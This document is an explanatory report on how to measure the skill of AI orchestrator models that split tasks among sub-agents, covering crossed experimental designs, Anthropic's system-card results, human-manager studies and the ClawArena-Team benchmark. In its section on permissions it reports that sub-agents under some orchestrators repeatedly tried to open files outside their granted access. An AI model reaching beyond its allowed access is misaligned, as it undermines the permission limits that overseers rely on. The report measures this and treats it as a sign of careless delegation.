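# Measuring how well one AI model coordinates others

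## What an orchestrator does and what it means to be good at it

Many AI systems now use one language model, the orchestrator, to direct others. The orchestrator splits a task into parts, gives each part to another model instance, called a sub-agent, with instructions, and combines the results. Papers and product pages also call the orchestrator the lead agent, the main agent or the manager. A sub-agent may run the same model as the orchestrator or a smaller, cheaper one.

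Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, wrote in March that coding agents now widely support this arrangement. The AI company Anthropic advertises its model Claude Fable 5.2 as "our strongest lead agent" on the product page of the same name, and reports that in testing it could coordinate hundreds of sub-agents, or even more than a thousand. The benchmark table on that page covers coding, web search, computer use and many other skills, but not leading sub-agents.

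A model's score when it works alone can overstate or understate what it achieves with helpers. In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on workplace tasks, with and without sub-agents. When they could delegate, most of the six open models did better and needed fewer steps, but cost more. The two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also cost more but did worse.

### One task from start to finish

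Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* gives the example of identifying the board members of the companies in the information technology part of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. A single agent searched slowly, one query after another, and failed to find the answer, but a team with an orchestrator found it. Anthropic's orchestrator starts three to five sub-agents at once, and the walkthrough below assumes five. The walkthrough follows the steps of Anthropic's system, but its details are hypothetical.

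The orchestrator's first job is decomposition. It has to split a list of several dozen companies into five parts that cover everything and don't overlap, which it can do by giving each searcher a fifth of the list. If it instead sent one searcher to company websites, another to regulatory filings and a third to news reports, they would all look up the same companies. The orchestrator also has to judge whether to split the task at all. Early versions of Anthropic's system sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple query, so its engineers wrote rules of thumb into the prompt: one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a direct comparison, and perhaps more than ten for complex research.

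The orchestrator then delegates, which means choosing which sub-agent does each part and telling it what to do. The models it can use as sub-agents are called the pool. In one of Anthropic's tests, all the sub-agents ran Claude Sonnet 4, so the orchestrator had no choice of model. Other systems give it more choice. In *AOrchestra* (2026), a framework for creating sub-agents during a run, the orchestrator defines each sub-agent by an instruction, a context, a set of tools and a model.

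The written instruction is called the brief, and it is often all the sub-agent knows about the task. Anthropic advises that a brief include an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. In the board example, the brief would name the companies, ask for the latest annual filing, list the columns of the table to send back, and tell the sub-agent to leave the remaining companies alone. Short briefs worked badly. For example, when the orchestrator wrote little more than "research the semiconductor shortage", one sub-agent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

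The five searchers now work in parallel. Each has its own context window (the text a model can consider at one time), reads pages that the orchestrator never sees, and returns only a summary. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* gives this as a main reason to use sub-agents in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. OpenAI's *Subagents* makes the same case, explaining that a long conversation gets less reliable as it fills with logs and exploration notes. But the orchestrator then has to judge work it did not watch. In Anthropic's research system, it also could not correct a sub-agent partway through, because it waited for the whole batch to finish.

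The orchestrator therefore has to check what the sub-agents return. Suppose one table lacks two companies and another lists a director who resigned in the spring. The orchestrator has to notice these problems from the summaries, then either send out another search or accept them. Ding and colleagues call each batch of simultaneous sub-agents a wave, and a run can have none, one or several. Some systems give part of the checking to other sub-agents. In the workflows that Anthropic announced in *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, some agents try to refute what others have found before the results go into the answer.

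The last step is aggregation. A director who sits on two boards may appear in two searchers' reports, once with a middle initial and once without, and only the orchestrator has both reports. Copying the five tables into one document would leave the duplicate in. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of this kind of management, scores only the integrated answer, so an orchestrator that faithfully relays correct reports can still fail.

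*From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) defines the harness as the structured layer of software around a model, including its tool interface, control loop, memory and verification. For an orchestrator, the harness's rules for starting sub-agents matter most. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts them only when the user explicitly asks, so an orchestrator in that harness has no chance to show good or bad judgement about when to delegate.

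### Orchestrator quality as a quantity

Write *m* for the model that acts as orchestrator, *P* for the pool, *H* for the harness, *T* for the set of tasks and *B* for the budget, which may cap tokens, money, time or the number of sub-agents. Orchestrator quality is then the expected score of the finished result:

Q(m; P, H, T, B) = E[ s(t, y) ]

Here *t* is a task from *T*, *y* is what the system produces for it, and *s* is the scoring rule. The expectation runs over the tasks and also over repeated runs of the same task, because agents that start from identical prompts can take quite different paths. A single value of Q is not very informative, since it goes up whenever the sub-agents get better. The useful quantity is a difference:

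Q(m₁; P, H, T, B) − Q(m₂; P, H, T, B)

With everything after the semicolon equal, and enough runs to average out luck, only the change of orchestrator can explain the gap.

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally describes an agent team with nearly the same components in different notation, including a budget. *AOrchestra* instead makes cost part of the objective, with a weight λ that sets how much performance a given saving is worth. Both approaches are workable, but they can rank two orchestrators differently because a budget cap gives no credit to a model for solving the task with half the money.

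A claim about *m* holds for the *P*, *H*, *T* and *B* used in the test. It generalizes beyond them only if the testers varied them, because each of the four can change the result.

An orchestrator's score can depend on the pool of sub-agents it coordinates. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) tested an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants. When the orchestrator reasoned at length before acting, it scored 23.0, 23.0 and 23.6 with small, medium and large sub-agents. Those results alone would suggest that the pool hardly matters, but with that reasoning switched off, scores differed more with sub-agent size, 7.9 against 13.3. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own benchmark, whose pool never changes. Stronger sub-agents might make up for a careless orchestrator's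 mistakes, and weaker ones might force even a careful orchestrator to coordinate badly. Crossed designs address this by pairing every orchestrator with every pool. *OptAgent* (2026) tested 25 pairings on building-management tasks and found that accuracy depended mainly on the orchestrator.

A model's score as an orchestrator also depends partly on the harness, the software it runs in. Gao and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 as orchestrator in two frameworks, their own and *AOrchestra*, which runs sub-agents one at a time. On questions about large collections of documents, it scored 48.8 in their framework and 36.0 in *AOrchestra*. On broad web searches, its scores were nearly equal, at 38.7 and 38.6.

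Even when every model gets the same harness, the harness can favor the model it was written for. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports a survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Among those whose company had replaced the model in a working AI system and kept the rest, 70% said the swap took a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and 13% said it took almost none. The survey covers production systems in general, not just orchestrators, but it suggests that software comes to depend on how a particular model behaves. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* advises developers to review harness instructions that they wrote for earlier models, and has a section on sessions that start more sub-agents than the task needs.

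Ding and colleagues judged that a single agent was already efficient enough for 77 of their 166 tasks. A test made up of those tasks would reward orchestrators that don't use their sub-agents, while one made up of the other 89 would reward those that delegate readily.

Budget may be the easiest of the four to overlook. Anthropic reports that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) as an ordinary chat. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. If one orchestrator can start twenty sub-agents and another is limited to four, some of the difference in their scores comes from using more tokens, not from coordinating better.

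### Solving, routing and system scores

An orchestrator can score well without coordinating well. Suppose the model in the board example can recall most of the directors from its training data. It sends out five careless briefs, gets back five poor tables and fills the gaps from memory. Its Q is high, and its lead over a model that recalls fewer directors does come from the orchestrator, but the run shows solo ability rather than skill at coordination.

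It is not obvious which knowledge should count as part of an orchestrator's skill. Knowing that companies list their directors in annual filings helps it write better briefs and seems a fair part of the job, but knowing the directors' names does not. The formula cannot separate the two kinds of knowledge, so the tasks and the harness have to be designed to do it. Gao and colleagues barred their orchestrators from answering or using tools, and hid part of each task's context from them.

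Very easy tasks cause a different problem, because a model can get every answer right whether or not it breaks the work into parts. *OrchestraBench* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 small arithmetic problems with three operations, and had it either answer in a single step or break the problem into three. Every final answer was right in both conditions, so scoring only final answers would have rated them equally. But the three-step version produced all of the intermediate results that a sub-agent could have handled, while the single-step version produced only 37% of them.

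The same model can also perform differently alone and as an orchestrator. In Gao and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 40.1 alone and 34.3 as orchestrator on a task of finding and downloading the right files. On broad web searches, it scored 7.0 alone and 19.1 as orchestrator. The second gap partly reflects the help of the other models it could call on, but neither solo score would have predicted the result with a team.

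Routing is a narrower job than orchestration. A router picks one model for each query, often to save money, and is frequently a separate policy trained only to make that choice. It does not split the task or combine results. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. For example, *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) uses "orchestration" to mean selecting the agent with the highest expected utility, which this report calls routing.

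Some cases are borderline. One of the workflows in Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) handles a request to explain part of a program. A classifier agent first looks at how many files are involved and how the code fits together, then sends the request to Sonnet or Opus depending on the complexity it expects. On its own, this is routing with some research beforehand. If an orchestrator wrote the workflow and this is one step in it, the choice is one of the orchestrator's delegation decisions, and an evaluator can reasonably grade it as one. High accuracy on that step still wouldn't settle Q, because a model can pick the right sub-agent every time and brief it badly.

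The score of a whole multi-agent system is the hardest of these to separate from orchestrator quality, because Q is itself a system score. The difference is in what is being compared. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents beat Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal research test. Because Opus 4 is on both sides of that comparison, the result is evidence for the value of adding helpers, a harness and many tokens, but it doesn't show whether Opus 4 leads a team better than another model would.

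A harder case is the rewrite of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. Its developer, Jarred Sumner, used Claude Code's workflows to port it from one programming language to another in eleven days. Anthropic reports that the result was roughly 750,000 lines of code and passed 99.8% of the existing tests. Claude wrote the scripts that coordinated hundreds of sub-agents, so some of the credit surely belongs to the orchestrator. But Sumner knew the program, two reviewers went over each file, and a loop kept fixing the code until the build and the tests ran clean. With the same support, a weaker orchestrator might have taken only slightly longer, or might never have finished. The only way to find out is to repeat the port with another model in charge and everything else the same.

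## Experiments that change only the orchestrator

An experimenter measures Q(m₁) − Q(m₂) by running the same system twice and changing only the orchestrator. A result from a single pool of sub-agents may hold only for that pool, so some experimenters use a crossed design, which pairs every orchestrator with each of several pools.

### The additive model

Let *i* number the orchestrators, *j* the pools and *k* the repeated runs of one pairing. Statisticians commonly describe scores from a crossed design as a sum:

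Yᵢⱼₖ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

Here μ is the mean score over all pairings. The orchestrator effect αᵢ is orchestrator *i*'s average score over all the pools, minus μ. The pool effect βⱼ is the average score with pool *j* over all the orchestrators, minus μ. The interaction γᵢⱼ is what remains of a pairing's expected score after subtracting these three terms. It can arise, for example, because one orchestrator's style of brief suits one kind of sub-agent. The noise εᵢⱼₖ is the random variation in a single run. By convention, the orchestrator effects sum to zero, as do the pool effects, and the interactions sum to zero along every row and column.

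When two orchestrators have the same pool, the mean and the pool effect cancel, and the expected gap between them is

(α₁ − α₂) + (γ₁ⱼ − γ₂ⱼ)

Testing every orchestrator with the same pool of models removes the pool effect but not the interaction between orchestrator and pool. One pool is enough to rank the orchestrators if that interaction is small, but if it is large, the ranking depends on which pool the tester picked.

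The scores in the table below are invented. Suppose orchestrator A writes briefs that spell out every step, while orchestrator B states the goal and leaves the method to the sub-agent. Weak sub-agents need the steps, and strong ones do better without them.

| Invented scores | Weak pool | Strong pool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator A | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Orchestrator B | 44 | 82 | 63 |
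| Average | 52 | 76 | 64 |

The orchestrator effects are +1 for A and −1 for B, and the pool effects are −12 for weak and +12 for strong. If these effects simply added, A with the weak pool would score 64 + 1 − 12 = 53. It scores 60, so the interaction is +7. The same arithmetic gives −7 for A with the strong pool, −7 for B with the weak pool and +7 for B with the strong pool.

Orchestrator A leads B by 16 points with the weak pool and trails by 12 with the strong one. In any two-by-two table, the two gaps are 2(α + γ) and 2(α − γ), where α is the orchestrator effect and γ is the interaction, so the ranking flips whenever γ is larger in magnitude than α. A tester using only the weak pool would therefore recommend A, and one using only the strong pool would recommend B, even though both tests were fair. Averaged over both pools, A leads by two points, which is little help to a developer choosing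 an orchestrator for one pool.

Each pairing needs more than one run, because otherwise the tester can't tell the interaction from noise.

### Claude Opus 4.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, a document on the model's capabilities and safety, describes an experiment of this kind in a short section on multi-agent search. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 and the less capable Sonnet 4.5 as orchestrators, with sub-agents of three strengths: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. It also tested single agents for comparison. The tasks were difficult information-retrieval problems from an internal benchmark.

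The orchestrator could not search. Its only tool started sub-agents in parallel, and each could search the web and open pages. In another test in the same document, on a benchmark with a fixed collection of about 100,000 web pages, the orchestrator had the same search tools as its sub-agents. A strong model could do much of that research itself, so that test is a weaker measure of how well it delegates.

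Anthropic's written findings give five scores, in percent. A dash marks a combination for which they give no number.

| Sub-agents | Opus 4.5 as orchestrator | Sonnet 4.5 as orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model works alone) | 74.8 | – |
| Haiku 4.5 | 87.0 | – |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4 | 66.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | 92.3 | – |

The row with Sonnet 4.5 sub-agents is the most informative. Opus 4.5 beat Sonnet 4.5 as orchestrator by 18.9 points there, and better sub-agents can't explain the gap because both orchestrators had the same ones. If models work best with copies of themselves, these sub-agents should have favored Sonnet 4.5.

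Changing the sub-agents made less difference than changing the orchestrator. With Opus 4.5 as the orchestrator, scores ranged from 85.4 with the worst pool of sub-agents to 92.3 with the best, a difference of 6.9 points. A Sonnet 4.5 team under a Sonnet 4.5 orchestrator did worse than Opus 4.5 working alone. *OptAgent*'s crossed test on building management also suggests that the choice of orchestrator matters more.

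Going from an all-Sonnet team to an all-Opus team adds 25.8 points: 18.9 from replacing the orchestrator and 6.9 from then replacing the sub-agents. The split could be different if the sub-agents were replaced first. It would be the same only if replacing the orchestrator adds as much with Opus sub-agents as with Sonnet ones, which can't be checked because there is no number for Opus 4.5 sub-agents under Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic does report that Opus 4.5's advantage as orchestrator was "robust across all levels of subagent intelligence". That rules out a reversal like the one in the invented table, but the advantage could still have been much larger with one pool of sub-agents than with another.

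Surprisingly, Opus 4.5 scored higher with Haiku 4.5 sub-agents (87.0) than with Sonnet ones (85.4), even though Haiku is the weakest of the three models. Anthropic charted error margins calculated from three to eight attempts at each problem, but in the text it gives neither their values nor the number of problems. The 1.6-point difference may well be chance, so the safe conclusion is that Haiku sub-agents did no worse than Sonnet ones. Perhaps any of these models can carry out a narrow search if the brief is good. The 18.9-point gap between orchestrators is much harder to attribute to chance.

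This is strong evidence that the choice of orchestrator can matter a great deal when the sub-agents stay the same, but it comes from a single developer, Anthropic, which wrote the benchmark, ran the test and sells all the models in it. Anthropic has not published the benchmark, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment or check the questions. The test also covers only search, which often splits into independent parts. A model good at dividing up searches might be poor at dividing up a large change to a program, where one sub-agent's edit can break another's.

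The section also mentions no limit on tokens or the number of sub-agents, so part of Opus 4.5's lead may come from starting more searches.

A deeper problem is that the orchestrator can still use what it already knows, even without a search tool. Suppose a question asks for an obscure scientist who fits five clues. A model that already knows of two plausible candidates can send its sub-agents to check those two. A model that knows of none has to send them out to find candidates, which is much harder. Even if both models divided the work and briefed their sub-agents equally well, the first would answer correctly more often. Anthropic could have estimated how much this matters by having each model answer the questions with no tools and no sub-agents, but it doesn't report such a test on this benchmark. The 18.9 points therefore reflect both skill at orchestrating and knowledge of the subject.

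### Later tests by Anthropic

Some later Anthropic evaluations keep parts of this design but don't compare orchestrators. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the orchestrator's only tool is again the one that starts sub-agents, but Anthropic compares the team only with a single agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers three harnesses: an orchestrator that waits for all its sub-agents to finish, an orchestrator that can keep working while they run, and a fixed team of equals with one designated leader. Every team consists of copies of Opus 4.8, so these results show how the harnesses differ and how much a team helps.

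Both documents report team scores on BrowseComp, but comparing them would not isolate the orchestrator's effect, because the later team uses Opus 4.8 for its sub-agents as well as its orchestrator. Anthropic also limited the Opus 4.6 orchestrator to 1 million tokens on that benchmark and set no limit for the Opus 4.8 orchestrator that waits for its sub-agents.

The Decoder, a technology news site, describes another Anthropic result, in which a model called Fable 5 planned for Sonnet 5 sub-agents. The combination reached 96% of Fable 5's performance on BrowseComp at 46% of the cost. The result can help someone choose cheaper sub-agents, but it doesn't show how another orchestrator would have done with them.

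### Managers with several random teams

Economists face the same problem with human managers. A team may do well because its manager is good, because its workers are good, or because the manager suits those particular workers. In a company, better managers may also get better workers.

Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025), in *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, used random assignment to deal with this. They brought 555 people to a laboratory at the University of Essex and made 186 of them managers, half by lottery and half because they most wanted the job. Each manager led four teams in turn, with two workers per team, and the analysis covers 728 teams. An earlier version appeared in 2024 as *How Do You Find a Good Manager?*.

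The teams solved numerical, spatial and analytical problems for eight minutes. A team's score was the lowest of its three subject scores, so good work on numerical problems could not make up for neglecting the spatial ones. The manager decided who worked on what, could change the assignments at any time, and also solved problems. Only the manager's screen showed the team score, and it did not show which subject had the lowest score. Workers could see the score for the subject they were working on, so the manager had to ask them. The workers earned a fixed sum, so the manager could not motivate them with money.

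Before the teamwork, everyone took individual tests in the three subjects. Weidmann and colleagues used these to predict how well each team should do. In slightly simplified notation, their model for the score *G* of team *g* is

G_g = b_M · X_manager + b_W · X_workers + r_g

where the X terms are the individual test results, the b terms are weights estimated from the data, and the residual r_g is how far the team did better or worse than predicted. A manager's estimated contribution is the average residual of that manager's four teams.

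If each manager had led only one team, there would have been no way to tell whether a high residual came from good management, a lucky match with the team or an unusually good eight-minute session. Averaging over several random teams tends to shrink the effects of matching and chance (the interaction and noise in the additive model), while the manager's own contribution (the orchestrator effect) remains.

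Four teams are too few to average out all the luck. If σ_α is the true spread between managers and σ is the spread among one manager's teams, the variance of the four-team averages is σ_α² + σ²/4. The raw averages therefore exaggerate how much managers differ, and ranking AI orchestrators by their average scores has the same problem. Weidmann and colleagues instead fitted a multilevel model, which estimates the two spreads separately.

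In the study, a manager one standard deviation above average improved a team's score by 0.22 standard deviations after adjusting for individual test results, and by 0.28 without that adjustment. Raising the workers' problem-solving skill by one standard deviation added about 0.27, so a good manager mattered roughly as much as good workers.

A check on held-out data supports the main result. Managers' contributions in three rounds predicted how their teams did in the fourth, which would not happen if those managers had only been lucky in the teams they were matched with. The evidence is weaker for the 90 managers chosen by lottery. Two analyses restricted to them gave estimates of 0.18 and 0.25, and the smaller one was not statistically significant.

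Weidmann and colleagues used the lottery group to simulate different ways of appointing managers. Choosing those who did best on a test of economic decision-making gave significantly better managers than choosing those who solved the most problems alone. In that test, participants assign imaginary workers to tasks according to their strengths, which is more like delegating than like solving the problems themselves. Good managers also made about half as many monitoring errors as others, meaning they were better at making sure someone was working on the bottleneck. Monitoring mattered more than matching workers to tasks. This may not carry over to AI orchestrators, many of which can't watch their sub-agents work, but it is a reason not to judge an orchestrator only by which sub-agents it picks.

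The laboratory measure also predicted promotions at work. Weidmann and colleagues found LinkedIn career records for 73 of the managers, and those who scored one standard deviation higher had received 0.16 more promotions per year, against an average of 0.25. The sample is small and the managers are young, but evaluations of AI orchestrators could likewise compare test scores with results in real projects.

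### People in charge of AI agents

A second experiment is closer to AI orchestration because some of the helpers were language models. Weidmann, Xu and Deming had 249 people lead six teams of humans and six teams of AI agents in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025). Roughly half led the human teams first. All the AI agents ran OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the part with AI teams was a fixed-pool test with people as the orchestrators.

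Each team had a leader and three followers and solved a "hidden profile" puzzle, in which every member holds clues that the others can't see. In one puzzle the team had to identify a rare fish and the virus that had infected it, with five options for each. Some clues ruled out an option and others were irrelevant. Followers could write only to the leader, who had to collect the clues, decide which mattered and spread 100 percentage points over the five options. When the combined clues still left several options open, the right answer was to divide the points equally among them. An AI orchestrator is in much the same position when it combines reports on pages it hasn't read.

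Leaders made a large difference. Replacing an average leader with one who was a standard deviation better raised a team's score by about 0.65 standard deviations. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, and those one standard deviation below solved 10%. The leader's identity explained 57% of the variation in scores with AI followers and 50% with human followers. Both percentages somewhat overstate the leaders' effect, because each leader had six teams, and with that number purely random scores would give about 17%.

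Some leaders may have been better at puzzles or faster at typing, so Weidmann and colleagues tested everyone beforehand on typing, fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and similar puzzles that each person solved alone with all the clues. Most of the leader effect remained after adjusting for these skills. Weidmann and colleagues found an adjusted effect of around 0.55, while *Leadership Skills*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives about 0.52 with AI agents and 0.46 with humans.

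The adjustment removes only what the tests measured. A leader who was unusually good at keeping track of many clues in a chat, but not on paper, would still look like a good leader. The adjustment can also remove too much, since intelligence probably helps people both lead and solve puzzles.

The experiment also crossed every leader with two very different pools, humans and AI agents, and so gives a rough idea of how large the interaction was. The correlation between a leader's scores with the two was 0.81 after correction for measurement noise, and 0.67 before it. Suppose each leader's score with a pool is a general part, α, plus a part specific to that pool, γ, and that the specific parts are unrelated and equally variable. The corrected correlation is then

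ρ = σ_α² / (σ_α² + σ_γ²)

which means that about four-fifths of the lasting differences between leaders were common to both pools. After the adjustment for individual skills the corrected correlation was 0.69, so about seven-tenths were. A leader who did well with one kind of follower usually did well with the other, but not always.

Leaders who did well asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their teams. How much they wrote made no clear difference. Skill at recognizing emotions in faces predicted success with both human and AI followers, though slightly less with AI. Positive language was associated with better results in human teams, but only weakly in AI teams. Some leaders said that strong human followers were better at filtering information and sometimes suggested how to approach the puzzle. The AI followers were all much alike, so the test provides little evidence about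 leading a mixed team.

The AI version cost $23 per participant instead of $114, and it ran without supervision. An experimenter can also give every orchestrator a fresh copy of the same sub-agents, and so can test every orchestrator with every set of sub-agents instead of relying on random assignment to even out the teams. With human helpers, two managers can never have exactly the same team, because people get tired and learn from one round to the next.

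AI experiments compare too few orchestrators. Weidmann and colleagues could estimate how much puzzle-solving skill contributes to a team's score because they had 249 leaders, some of whom were good at puzzles and poor at leading, or the reverse. Anthropic compared only two models, which is too few for a regression to estimate how much of the gap between their teams' scores comes from solo ability.

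## Benchmarks that give every orchestrator the same sub-agents

In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025) released MA-Gym, a simulator in which a "manager agent" runs projects such as launching an airline route or recalling a product. The manager starts with a graph of tasks and a pool of AI workers and simulated human workers, and it can assign tasks, split them, reorder them or send messages. Across 20 such projects, GPT-5 scored 0.31 out of 1 for reaching the goals when it chose one action at a time, and 0.50 when it assigned every task at the start.

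Both of those scores come from GPT-5. Masters and colleagues also reran the step-by-step version with GPT-4.1 as manager and changed nothing else, so the comparison is a small test of two managers with the same sub-agents. GPT-5 reached more of the goals, most clearly on analytics and product launches, but the two models did about equally well at respecting constraints and communicating with the client. They assigned tasks at similar rates but otherwise managed very differently. GPT-5 split tasks 217 times and sent 213 messages, while GPT-4.1 split tasks 15 times and sent 509 messages. Frequent splitting isn't necessarily a sign of a good orchestrator. The version that assigned everything at the start never revised its plan and still beat step-by-step GPT-5 on goals, though it did worse on constraints.

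In MA-Gym, the project is already divided into tasks and the team is already assembled. Two 2026 benchmarks, ClawArena-Team (Xiong and colleagues, June) and SwarmBench (Gao and colleagues, August), leave the orchestrator to divide the work and assemble the team, but give every orchestrator the same pool of sub-agents.

### How ClawArena-Team makes delegation necessary

Xiong and colleagues wanted tasks that no orchestrator could finish alone, however capable. Their benchmark has 41 scenarios from law, medicine, engineering, business and science. Each consists of a workspace of files and a series of user requests, which they call rounds. There are 258 rounds in all. The files include emails, logs, spreadsheets, medical images, recorded interviews and screen recordings, spread over at least eight folders, some of them irrelevant.

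The orchestrator reads only text. If it opens an image, it gets a placeholder and a suggestion to delegate. It also can't open some parts of the workspace, even when they contain only text, so a sub-agent has to read them and report back. Some images and recordings come with a plausible but wrong text version. In one incident investigation, the transcript gives a different figure from the recording, and the orchestrator fails if it uses the transcript's figure instead of sending a sub-agent to listen to the recording.

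New files also arrive before 44 of the 258 rounds. About two-fifths of these updates replace existing files, so the orchestrator has to work out which of its earlier answers are now wrong. Other rounds call for several sub-agents at once, or for a choice between starting a new sub-agent and returning to one that has already worked on the problem.

Every orchestrator creates its sub-agents from the same three types: text, vision (images and video), and audio. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, runs the text and vision sub-agents, and a much smaller Gemma model runs the audio ones. The orchestrator chooses each sub-agent's type, writes its brief, and decides which tools and files it may use. The orchestrator can also run sub-agents in parallel or in the background, resume an earlier one, or write a short program to coordinate several.

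Gemma 4 31B is also one of the twelve orchestrators that Xiong and colleagues tested. It completed 56.6% of the rounds, while Claude Fable 5 completed 74.4% with the same sub-agents. But the orchestrator can also read text, edit files and run commands itself in the folders open to it, so some of the 17.8-point gap may come from Fable 5's own work rather than from how it coordinated the sub-agents.

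A script, rather than a language model, checks the result of every round. The same code generates the files, the right answers and the checks. For each scenario, Xiong and colleagues confirmed that a correct answer passes and that deliberately wrong ones fail. They then ran the whole system on the scenario and loosened any check that rejected a valid answer, for example because its fields were in a different order. Some good answers probably still fail, such as a careful "it depends" where the check allows only one value.

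### The Subagent-Management Score

Xiong and colleagues combine five measurements into a Subagent-Management Score (SMS):

SMS = TCR × (TPP + ROC + WPP + MCA) / 4

| Part | What it measures | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TCR, task completion rate | Share of rounds that pass their checks | 74.4% |
| TPP, tool-permission precision | Of the kinds of tool a sub-agent received, the share it used | 76.4% |
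| ROC, read-only compliance | 0 if a sub-agent that should only read got a tool that can change files, otherwise 1 | 98.8% |
| WPP, workspace-permission precision | Files a sub-agent opened, divided by files it was allowed to open | 49.2% |
| MCA, modality-choice accuracy | 1 if a vision sub-agent really looked at images or video, or an audio one listened to audio; text sub-agents always get 1 | 97.9% |

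For Fable 5, the last four average 80.6%, so its SMS is 0.744 × 0.806 = 0.600.

The completion rate is an outcome measure, which scores the finished work. The other four are process measures, which score the orchestrator's decisions along the way. Their average can't exceed 1, so they can lower an orchestrator's score but not raise it.

The table below gives the results for all twelve orchestrators, in percent except for cost. The management column is the average of the four process measures.

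| Orchestrator | Completed | Management | SMS | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 74.4 | 80.6 | 60.0 | $92.80 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.8 | 77.0 | 53.8 | $23.70 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.6 | 80.3 | 51.0 | $43.30 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.3 | 76.0 | 50.4 | $22.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.2 | 78.6 | 49.7 | $19.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.5 | 75.8 | 49.6 | $20.50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 64.3 | 76.2 | 49.0 | $28.70 |
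| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.6 | 78.8 | 48.5 | $39.70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.9 | 78.8 | 46.4 | $1.70 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 60.9 | 76.3 | 46.4 | $15.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56.6 | 77.5 | 43.9 | $3.50 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 34.5 | 44.3 | 15.3 | $0.80 |

Fable 5 scores well above the other models, and GLM-4.7-Flash scores far below them. The remaining ten are within 9.9 points of each other, and their order depends partly on how the score weights its parts. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 completed 66.3% of the rounds and GPT-5.5 completed 63.6%, but GPT-5.5 ranks higher, at 51.0 against 50.4. This is mainly because GLM-5.2's sub-agents used only 67.4% of the kinds of tool they received, while GPT-5.5's used 79.9%. If the average left out tool permissions, GLM-5.2 would lead by about 52 to 51.

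The right ranking depends on what the user cares about. A developer might reasonably prefer GLM-5.2 if the sub-agents work in a sealed test environment, but perhaps not if they can reach customer records. Xiong and colleagues ran each model only once, so the difference of seven completed rounds between the two could be luck.

The process measures do little to separate the better models. Excluding GLM-4.7-Flash, the average of these measures ranges only from 75.8 to 80.6 across the remaining eleven models, while the completion rate ranges from 56.6 to 74.4. Their SMS is therefore roughly the completion rate reduced by a fifth to a quarter. Read-only compliance and modality choice are at least 92% for all eleven models, so half of the average barely varies.

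An orchestrator can also score well on modality choice by using only text sub-agents, which always get full marks on this measure. If it relies on a false transcript and never creates an audio sub-agent to check it, it fails the round but loses no points for modality choice. Xiong and colleagues found that orchestrators created few vision and audio sub-agents, but usually gave them suitable work when they did.

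### Permissions, costs and recurring mistakes

No orchestrator reached 50% on workspace permissions, so sub-agents could typically open at least twice as many files as they did. Xiong and colleagues call this the bottleneck of management. Broad access lets a misbehaving sub-agent do more damage, and irrelevant files can fill its context.

A good score is hard to define, though. An orchestrator often sends a sub-agent into a folder because it doesn't know what is there. If the sub-agent finds the answer in the tenth of twenty likely files, neither agent has made a mistake, but the score is 50%. To get 100%, the orchestrator would often have to know where the answer is before the search starts.

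Xiong and colleagues also counted how often sub-agents tried to open something outside their permissions. The average number of attempts per sub-agent was 0.48 under GPT-5.5, 5.78 under DeepSeek V4 Pro and 11.44 under GLM-4.7-Flash. Every orchestrator used the same Gemma models as sub-agents, so the cause must lie in the instructions or permissions the orchestrators gave them. DeepSeek V4 Pro's workspace-permission precision was about the same as GPT-5.5's (46.3% against 47.5%), so stricter permissions alone don't explain the gap between those two. Perhaps DeepSeek V4 Pro's briefs more often sent sub-agents to files it hadn't given them access to. These attempts don't count toward SMS, even though they seem a fairly direct sign of careless delegation.

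Cost and score are only loosely related. The most expensive run cost more than 100 times as much as the cheapest, while the highest SMS was less than four times the lowest. Fable 5 cost about four times as much as Gemini 3.5 Flash and scored 6.2 points higher. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 all cost more than Gemini 3.5 Flash and scored lower. DeepSeek V4 Pro came within five points of GPT-5.5. Its run cost $1.70, largely because of a steep discount on text the model has already processed.

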